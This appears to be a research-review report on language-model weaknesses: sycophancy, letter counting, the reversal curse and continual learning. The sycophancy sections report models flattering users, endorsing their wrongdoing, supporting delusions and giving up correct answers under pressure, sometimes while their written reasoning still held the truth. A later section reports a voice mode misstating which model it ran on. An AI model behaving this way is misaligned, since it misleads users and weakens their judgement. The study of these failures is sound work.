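When the user instead objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models typically dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, the copy trained only on worked examples gave in the most, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage of training.

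The study also shows why counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 2 points on its internal scale, and a user's claim moves it 3 points towards a wrong one, so its answer changes. If post-training raises the initial preference to 6 points, the same claim can still move the model by 3 points, but its answer stays the same. The model looks more independent, although the user has influenced it just as much. A stronger initial preference also makes the model harder to correct when its answer is wrong.

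The two studies conflict on one point. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested did badly under pushback, while those that Yao and colleagues tested mostly held firm. Differences between the tests may explain this. Yao and colleagues used a single objection with no argument, while Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, which a base model could reasonably treat as evidence.

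The largest of the three studies suggests another explanation, that a recent base model may have learned some of an assistant's habits before post-training officially starts. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved copies from 30 lines of models. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on each moral story themselves, so that every copy started from the same answer. Most lines already yielded to users before post-training, which then raised or lowered the amount by a median of 11 percentage points. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points late in pretraining, when the developer added data containing instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect stayed low until training on the worked examples.

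Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on. In one story, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, although both were built on the same base model. A buyer can't assume that two products with the same base model will fail on the same questions.

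According to these findings, sycophancy comes from data and training steps that developers choose and could change, so it belongs mainly in the training row of the classification. Better raters alone would probably not remove it, because much of it can arise before anyone rates a reply. All three studies used open models, most of them small. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the leading companies' products, because those companies have not released the saved copies of their models that this would require.

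### How OpenAI created and withdrew a sycophantic update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how much control a vendor has. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of extravagant flattery. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

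OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful. One was an additional training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update after standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for sycophancy.

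OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. One round of post-training had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and OpenAI was able to undo that change within days. But the restored model was sycophantic too, so the reversal didn't show that OpenAI could remove sycophancy altogether.

Later models improved. In October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responded to simulated users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, including flattery and support for delusions. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and flattered users more often than it contradicted them.

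### Users trust the models that agree with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that users prefer flattery, which makes it harder to remove. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

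The 49% figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was "48% higher". A relative increase of 48% would put the models' rate at about 58%. But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure, which suggests an increase of 48 percentage points, to about 87%. The 49% also matches the average of the results on three sets of questions, 48, 51 and 47.

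The 51% comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in about half of them. The 47% comes from statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.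 The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who were criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose conduct was endorsed.

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher, trusted the model 6–9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described the model as objective. Neither a less friendly tone nor telling participants that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on their judgement.

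The experiments had no neutral condition, so the effects of flattery can't be separated from those of criticism. They also mostly measured what people said they would do after a single session, not what they did later. Even with those limits, the result on preferences bears on whether the problem will last. A developer that makes its chatbot more critical pays for the training and may lose customers, while much of the benefit goes to people its users would otherwise have treated badly. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require audits before release.

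The events of August 2025 support that worry. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained that the new model was cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Companies also face pressure to make models less agreeable, from bad publicity and from lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged delusions or suicide. Business buyers have different interests from people seeking comfort. An employer bears the consequences when a flattering analysis leads to a bad decision, so it has a reason to demand a more critical product, even if its employees would rate it lower.

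### The same model can behave differently in another product

The product layer differs between a vendor's website and its programming interface, and so can the amount of sycophancy.

Kirgis and colleagues compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's programming interface, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The programming interface offered versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that were meant to match those in ChatGPT. But GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website. It was also 40 times as likely to refer the user to outside help on the website. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse on the website.

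The date of the test mattered even more. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when tested through the programming interface. In October, under the same model name, the ratio was reversed. An AI grader scored both sets of conversations, and the study used only 14 opening messages, but a reversal this large shows that a model's name does not guarantee its behaviour, which matters for any long contract.

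Klem and Peters ran a much larger comparison, with 57,000 replies from four companies' products. They used Reddit posts to measure whether a model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's description of events. They also presented some conflicts from each side and counted how often a model cleared both sides of blame. The table combines the four measures.

| Product | Sycophantic replies on the website | Sycophantic replies through the programming interface |
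|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |

DeepSeek's figure comes mainly from the two-sided conflicts. It cleared both sides in 82% of cases through the programming interface and 43% on its website. Validation and gentle criticism are sometimes appropriate, so the totals partly reflect politeness. Clearing both sides is harder to excuse because the two verdicts contradict each other.

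Most research uses the programming interface because it is easier to automate. Published results may therefore understate the flattery employees encounter on a public website, or inaccurately describe the product a company builds for itself.

Memory and personalisation could add to these differences. In the opinion test by Yang and colleagues, the final models sided with the user more than 90% of the time after reading a short description of that person's beliefs. A product with memory can supply such a description automatically. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy's effects worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Both comparisons of websites and programming interfaces started each conversation afresh, so they did not test how a chatbot treats a user after storing months of information about them.

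### Pressure over long conversations

Most tests of sycophancy stop after one or two objections. The *SPINE* benchmark (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continues for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a stubborn user with a false belief. After reading each reply, it chooses its next tactic from a list of 24, such as an appeal to pity or to what everybody knows. A conversation ends early if the tested model states the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows how often this had happened after 5 and 25 turns, in 100 conversations about false facts and 100 about stereotypes.

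| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A small part of the failures on false facts, 2 to 8 points, comes from models that didn't give the correct fact even in their first reply. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers explicitly train them not to endorse prejudice but don't give them comparable training in defending facts. If so, the gap between the columns is further evidence that training can reduce the problem.

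Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20–26% for the other kinds of tactic. In conversations about false facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in within five turns 50% of the time when the user adapted to each reply, but only 20% of the time when the user followed a fixed script.

In 50–89% of the failures that the researchers could check, the model gave in even though its written reasoning still contained the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Giving such a model more facts would not have helped.

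Few customers will argue for 25 turns as persistently as a program built for it, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use. They are more relevant to a tutoring service, a companion app or a complaints line, where conversations are long and users may be upset.

### Does removing sycophancy make a model stubborn?

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on many of these tests, but it would be useless to a customer who had spotted a real mistake. For example, *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, applied an older test's scoring method to one set of conversations and found 25 changes of position, 14 of which were correct responses to new information.

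This danger exists in current products. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked models factual questions and then suggested a different answer, which was right in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% versus 78%), but it also accepted far fewer suggestions from credible sources, such as a textbook or an expert (27% versus 98%). Telling a model not to defer to the user also made it less responsive to good sources.

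Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is largely a misuse of the valuable ability to revise an answer when new information arrives. In another experiment, they told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, not the user. The models followed the user's false claim about as often as before. This is evidence against the idea that models agree only when there is a user to please, although ratings could still have taught them to give users' claims too much weight.

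*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in four small open models trained to resist pressure. On one set of factual claims, the training made one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, 33 percentage points less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, but also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence.

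They then trained the models on both skills together. Llama 3.1 improved at both on three of the four question sets, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But the combined training did not work reliably for every model. It mostly failed on Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure well from the start.

Some commercial models already separate the two skills better than others. Huang and Zhang also challenged models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a new calculation in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pressure. When it did, it usually ended with the right answer. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing a new calculation, and when the user stated an opposing view, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that only counts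 changed answers would treat Sonnet's corrections as faults, just like Haiku's changes from right to wrong.

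## Why did models miscount letters, and is that solved?

In August 2024, a user asked ChatGPT how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", and it answered two. The user spelled out the word and counted three, but ChatGPT stuck to two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces the exchange, which became a standard example of a capable system failing at something a child can do. Some businesses need a model to do similar tasks, such as checking part numbers or keeping a product description under 80 characters.

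### What the model receives

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) uses OpenAI's tool to show that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717. A tutorial by driptanil gets the same result by running the tokenizer's code. The letter "r" on its own has a different number, 81.

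Tokenizers split "strawberry" in different ways. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the pieces as "st", "raw" and "berry". A tokenizer may keep the word whole when it follows a space, as it does in most sentences.

The number 15717 doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's. A model can learn this only indirectly, from text that happens to reveal spelling, such as rhymes, typing errors and words that people spell out. Even a common word can appear in training text millions of times without anyone spelling it out. This weakens Yank-Jacobs's reason for doubting that tokens explain the failure, which is that "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens should be familiar.

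Models learn a good deal about spelling. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 open models and found that they held information about letters whatever the question, along with a second signal that depended on the question and was stronger in larger models. Models miscount letters partly because they have trouble using that information when they answer.

Models can count letters more easily if they spell the word out first. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking for the letters of "strawberry" in order, then asking how many r's are in that list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually failed the direct question but answered three when asked this way. Once the model has written out the letters, each one is usually a separate token in its input, so the model can compare each with "r".

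Spelling out a word can help a model count its letters only if the model does it before answering. In Opper's *How many R's are in strawberry?*, a poll of six models, GPT-5.2 answered two, then correctly counted three in its explanation.

### Separating three causes

Tokenisation may not be the only cause, though people often blame it for the whole problem. Models may also have miscounted because a model that answers immediately has to do all its counting in a single pass through the network, or because their training included too few examples of letter counting.

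*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) separated the first two causes. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked for the number of a's. In one version the letters ran together, so the tokenizer merged them into tokens of two to four letters. In another, quotation marks and commas kept each letter in its own token. The model could not use tools, and it either answered immediately or wrote a running count. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 strings.

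| Letters in the string | Merged, immediate answer | Merged, running count | Separate, immediate answer | Separate, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For the shorter strings, separating the letters added about 21 percentage points to accuracy, writing a running count added about 16, and doing both added 67. The changes work better together because the model has to work out how many a's each token contains and also keep a tally. With longer strings, neither change helped on its own.

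Even with both changes, GPT-4o mini got 44% of the longer strings wrong, so something else must also have caused errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same prompt and separated letters, was wrong 12.7% of the time. Better training may explain the difference, although the two models probably also differ in size and design.

The single pass limits how well a model can count, but the limit is easy to overstate. One way to count is to add one for each match, and *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) notes that a transformer with *N* layers can take at most *N* such steps in sequence. Attention can consider all the letters at once, but it averages them. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer with no information about word order cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", because half of the digits are ones in both. *When Can Transformers Count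 to n?* (2024) finds that the limit depends on the length of the text, the number of different tokens, and the size of the network's internal record of each token.

None of these results shows that transformers in general can't count. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, 2025) proves that they can express very complicated rules about how often tokens occur. The circuit limits discussed earlier don't rule out counting either, because a threshold gate works by counting its inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite those limits as a reason why transformers can't count, but they accept that a network as deep as GPT-4 should be able to count ten items internally.

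The pattern of mistakes points to the third cause, too little training. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that appear more than once in a word. Most letters appear in a given word once or not at all, so a model that has learned little about counting can often be right by answering zero or one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, usually "1".

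*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) concluded that tokenisation plays no fundamental role in miscounting, and found that giving models a word as single-letter tokens did not help. This result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but ordinary words seldom appear in that form during training, so models may not have learned to use it.

A more recent test again points to tokenisation. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models, the largest with 32 billion connections, how many letters various words contain. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, so length could explain some of the drop. The researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenisers cut these strings into smaller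 pieces than the words. Most of the 197 comparisons across all tasks showed no clear difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that did. Unfamiliar text is normally harder for a model, so the smaller pieces probably helped.

### Which remedies work beyond short English words?

| Remedy | Long strings | Unusual words | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the letters and a running count | Mistakes accumulate | Works if the model can spell the word | Probably weaker where training text is scarce |
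| Running code | Exact | Exact if the model copies the word correctly | Exact once someone defines what counts as a letter |
| Targeted training examples | Uncertain beyond the lengths in training | Likely to help if the examples are varied | Uncertain without examples in that language |
| Letters or bytes as input | Makes letters visible but does not keep the count | Yes | Depends on the writing system |

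Running code is the most general remedy. A one-line program counts letters in a contract as reliably as in a single word, but the product has to run it. In 2024, legoktm noted that users had to ask for Python, so they had to know already that the model might fail without it. Many current products can run code without being asked, but they don't always do so. The question must also be precise, because a program may count "R" separately from "r" and may store "é" as either one character or two.

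Larni and colleagues recommend using code for tasks that require keeping count through a long text. They asked models to copy out the passage between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best model was right 6.75% of the time. Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't reliably fix such weaknesses. When the prompt included four examples, doing so lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, from 95.2% to 88.6%.

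A program can generate any number of training examples for counting letters, with correct answers. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) adds 14 kinds of exercise to pretraining, including counting the characters in a passage.

Changing the input format is a bigger step because the developer has to train the model with it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps ordinary tokens but adds each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it. This improved letter counting by 14.8%, but it did not help the models reverse words. Models with and without the change scored 0% on that task, usually writing the word forwards.

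Some models don't use multi-letter tokens. CANINE reads characters, and ByT5 reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. Larni and colleagues describe both as more robust on character-level tasks, but most products don't use models of this kind. One drawback is that they need more computing, because "strawberry" takes up ten positions instead of three or fewer. Bytes also correspond less closely to letters outside English. A Russian letter usually takes two bytes, so a byte-level model still has to learn which pairs form letters.

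Ordinary tokenizers also split some languages into more tokens than others. In the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, a Russian request for a train ticket takes 28 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, 14 with GPT-5's and 27 with Claude's. A letter-counting result in English may therefore not apply to Russian, or even to another version of the same vendor's model.

### How to recognise a patch

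On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry". Users quickly tried "cranberry", which also has three, and ChatGPT told one of them it had only one. When TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.5, ChatGPT counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry". TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry". The model could also have memorised it, since the question had been widely discussed online. Either would explain why the improvement didn't extend to "cranberry".

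Misspelling "strawberry" can reveal that a model has memorised the answer. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, several Gemini 2.0 models said there were three r's in the misspelled word, which has four. One of the models' replies corrected the spelling without mentioning it.

A buyer can apply the same idea to material that nobody has discussed online:

- Take 50 of the company's own product names and codes, change a letter in some of them, and ask about several different letters.
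- Include strings of 10, 30 and 100 characters, and every language the product will handle.
- Calculate the right answers in a spreadsheet. In Excel, =LEN(A1)-LEN(SUBSTITUTE(A1,"r","")) counts the lower-case r's in cell A1.

A model patched for the famous question will answer it correctly but fail on similar ones. If accuracy is high on short strings but falls steadily as they get longer, the model is probably counting with written or internal steps. If accuracy stays near 100% at every length, the product is probably running code, and the buyer should check that the version they will receive can also run code.

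### Letter counting in 2026

Leading models now mostly count letters correctly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) lists letter counting among the weaknesses that have largely disappeared from newer models. Smaller models have also improved. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on word length, with four examples in the prompt. The model with 2 billion connections was right 69.8% of the time, and the one with 27 billion was right 95.8% of the time.

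Some products still miscount letters. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that the AI summaries in Google's search results found p's in the word "Google". In September, a video showed ChatGPT's voice mode spelling "seventeen" correctly and then counting three e's instead of four. It kept giving that answer despite repeated corrections. Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation for that mistake, because ChatGPT had already spelled out the letters.

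Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice mode had claimed to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so. The failure therefore came partly from how the product was built. A company that tests a vendor's best text model and then deploys its voice service may get a system that is much worse at counting letters.

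### Counting objects in images

Progress in counting letters has not carried over reliably to counting things in pictures. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on black dots and on photographs of objects such as apples. The table shows how often five of them gave exactly the right number when told to answer with only a number.

| Model | Up to 60 dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
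|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 74.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 66.7% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 58.9% | 14% |

The researchers used low reasoning settings, so the models might do better with more time to reason. But even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time when a photograph contained 61 to 80 objects. A perfect score on counting dots is weak evidence that a model can count objects in photographs, where they overlap and vary in appearance.

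The fixes for counting letters depend on having the exact text. Once a model has spelled out a word or passed it to a program, every letter is available to count. A photograph doesn't come with a list of the objects in it, so the model has to find them first. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the component that converts images into numbers for the language model. Developers usually train this component on pictures with captions, and the captions give almost no information about how many objects there are.

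Jia and colleagues tried the equivalent of spelling out the word by letting models place a numbered tag on each object and then look at the tagged image. On photographs with few objects, four of the nine models scored higher, but only one gain was statistically clear. On crowded photographs, no model improved reliably. Tagging requires accurate pointing, and GPT-5 mini's tags typically landed about 25 times as far from their objects as Gemini 3.7 Flash's did.

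Written reasoning raised the score of one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 23% to 41% on the crowded photographs, but it made little difference for most other models. On images with 80 or more dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row in six of its 30 written answers, and all six were right. In the other 24, it estimated the number of dots in each region and added up the estimates, which gave the right total eight times.

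The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that leading models often match or beat specialised counting systems when prompted to locate the objects first. The results from Jia and colleagues are less favourable, and suggest that this depends heavily on the model and the scene. The survey also cites research in which models consistently overestimated how certain their counts were. A retailer that counts stock from shelf photographs therefore can't rely on the model to flag doubtful counts, and should have staff recount a random sample of shelves.

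## Which weaknesses follow from how models store facts and take instructions?

A model counts letters better once it has spelled out the word, because the letters are then in its input. Many facts are also much easier for a model to use when they are in its prompt than when it saw them only in training. Critics often blame the design of language models for three related weaknesses: models recall some facts in only one direction, they don't learn from use, and they read instructions and documents as a single stream of text.

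### Recall in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is an example of the reversal curse, the failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named and tested this failure.

Facts about real people make a poor test, because outsiders can't see which way round the training text stated them. Berglund and colleagues therefore invented people and gave the finished GPT-3 model further training, called fine-tuning, on statements about them. Some statements put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways. The table shows how often the largest model gave the right answer.

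| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, the researchers found no sign that the model had learned anything. Given a description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Results were the same for models with 350 million and 175 billion connections. Adding other facts stated in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed, did not help.

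The researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent–child pairs it had got right, gave it the parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. Comparing 79% with 33% understates the gap, because the second test left out the pairs GPT-4 had got wrong in the first.

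Berglund and colleagues suggest an explanation based on next-token training. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" adjusts the network's weights so that the name makes the description more likely. This step doesn't require the network to predict the name from the description, so it doesn't build the reverse link.

Mayne's *Challenging AI Paper Claims with Practical Replication* cites the study as an example of a claimed limitation that rests on a flawed experiment. But a flaw in the fine-tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in networks they trained from scratch.

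The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. Every size of the model was right at least 96% of the time, and most were right every time. Attention lets the model use the name and the description together, so it only has to find the right words and copy them.

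If a company fine-tunes a model on its own records, and the records say "Part 7714 comes from Halden", the model may be able to name the supplier of part 7714 but not the part that Halden supplies. A search tool that puts the record in the prompt avoids the problem.

### Joining two stored facts

A model may correctly answer who wrote a novel and where that author was born, yet fail when asked in a single question where the novel's author was born. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues counted how often GPT-3 models answered both simple questions correctly but got the combined question wrong. Larger models improved faster on the simple questions than on the combined ones, so the gap did not close.

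The fixed number of layers is a likely explanation. The network has to retrieve the author's name before it can look up the birthplace, and by then the text may have passed the layers that hold the birthplace. Writing down the intermediate name helps, as it does when finding a grandmother in a family tree. Press and colleagues narrowed the gap with prompts that encouraged models to do this, and reasoning models do it routinely.

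Writing out steps helps less with reversal, because there is no intermediate fact to write down. A reasoning model could look for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother until her name came up. That might work for a film star, but it is unlikely to work when the answer is one of a million small suppliers.

### Cures for the reversal curse

Collecting more text doesn't solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most things are mentioned rarely, so even trillions of tokens of text will contain many facts in only one order. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and some other phrases in their normal order. These models were far better at reversal than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. They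 were also better at ordinary tasks when both kinds of model had the same text, though this meant processing about twice as many tokens.

Other researchers changed what the network has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learned in the usual way by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learned by filling in gaps in text. When recalling facts in reverse, GLM was right about 80% of the time and Llama 0% of the time. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The reversal curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a fix that keeps next-token prediction.

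These methods seem to teach a model both directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models could name a person from a description only if training had required them to predict the name. The networks seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. Similarly, a phone company could print a second directory sorted by number, but the first would still be searchable only by name.

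A model that reversed every statement would make new mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, every spaniel is a dog, but not every dog is a spaniel.

Newer models can probably name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Zero To Mastery's course *Exercise* asks students whether this means the curse is gone, and tells them to consider when each model's training data ends. The example became famous in 2023, so later training text states the fact in both orders. As with "strawberry", success on the famous case shows little about obscure ones. Training text usually states well-known facts in both orders, so the weakness is most likely to remain for facts that few people write about, including most of what a company knows about its own business.

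### Why a deployed model does not learn from its users

An employee who corrects a chatbot on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday, because conversations with users don't change the model's weights. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

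Memory features can hide this. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that Claude seems to remember things about its user because the product stores notes in a separate database and consults them when needed. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

Products use three main substitutes for learning. Search finds a relevant document when the user asks a question. A long prompt can hold a whole manual or case file, though the user pays for the model to read it. Memory carries notes from one conversation to the next. All three supply information that the weights lack. A customer can also correct or delete a wrong note far more easily than a fact stored in the weights.

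But a note is useful only if the product fetches it at the right moment. Suppose the memory holds a note that a client has moved to Lisbon, and an employee asks which office should handle the client's account. The question doesn't mention the move, so a search for similar words may miss the note. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test called ImprintBench, which checks whether a system can bring up such implicitly relevant facts, replace outdated beliefs, and combine new facts with old ones.

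Old notes can also make it harder for a model to recall newer ones. Song and colleagues describe research in which this interference was much stronger in models than in people. A model may therefore do better with only a customer's current address than with a full history of address changes. Notes also give a model instructions for a task, but not the practice that would make a person better at it.

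### Continual learning in 2026

The transformer's design doesn't prevent developers from training a model further after release. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. The same weights store many facts and skills, so a change that improves one can spoil another.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how further training can damage what a model has already learned. Luo and colleagues found that repeated fine-tuning weakened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that larger models lost more, at least among the sizes tested (1 to 7 billion connections). Tests with a benchmark called TRACE showed that training on new tasks can also erode a model's safety training. Some of the damage is less serious than it looks. Zheng and colleagues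 found that part of it was a loss of the ability to apply knowledge the model still had, and that this ability could be recovered.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing some of the original training text with the new text. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with models of up to 10 billion connections, the models forgot very little of the original material. But this is a planned round of training by a developer with access to the original data, which is very different from a chatbot learning from each customer.

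*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a small open model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model had to learn to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrote the instructions in the prompt without changing the weights. It improved the finance results by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain when the model moved on to biology. Only one method ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It changed the weights while training the model to stay close to its own earlier answers.

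The researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Methods that kept the model close to its earlier answers did poorly at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, adapted best but was sensitive to errors in the rewards. A method that protects old skills well may therefore also preserve old mistakes. None of the eight methods was best at everything.

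Other researchers are trying to do without outside storage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a method, still at the research stage, that writes each new text into the model's weights and trains the model to choose where to store it.

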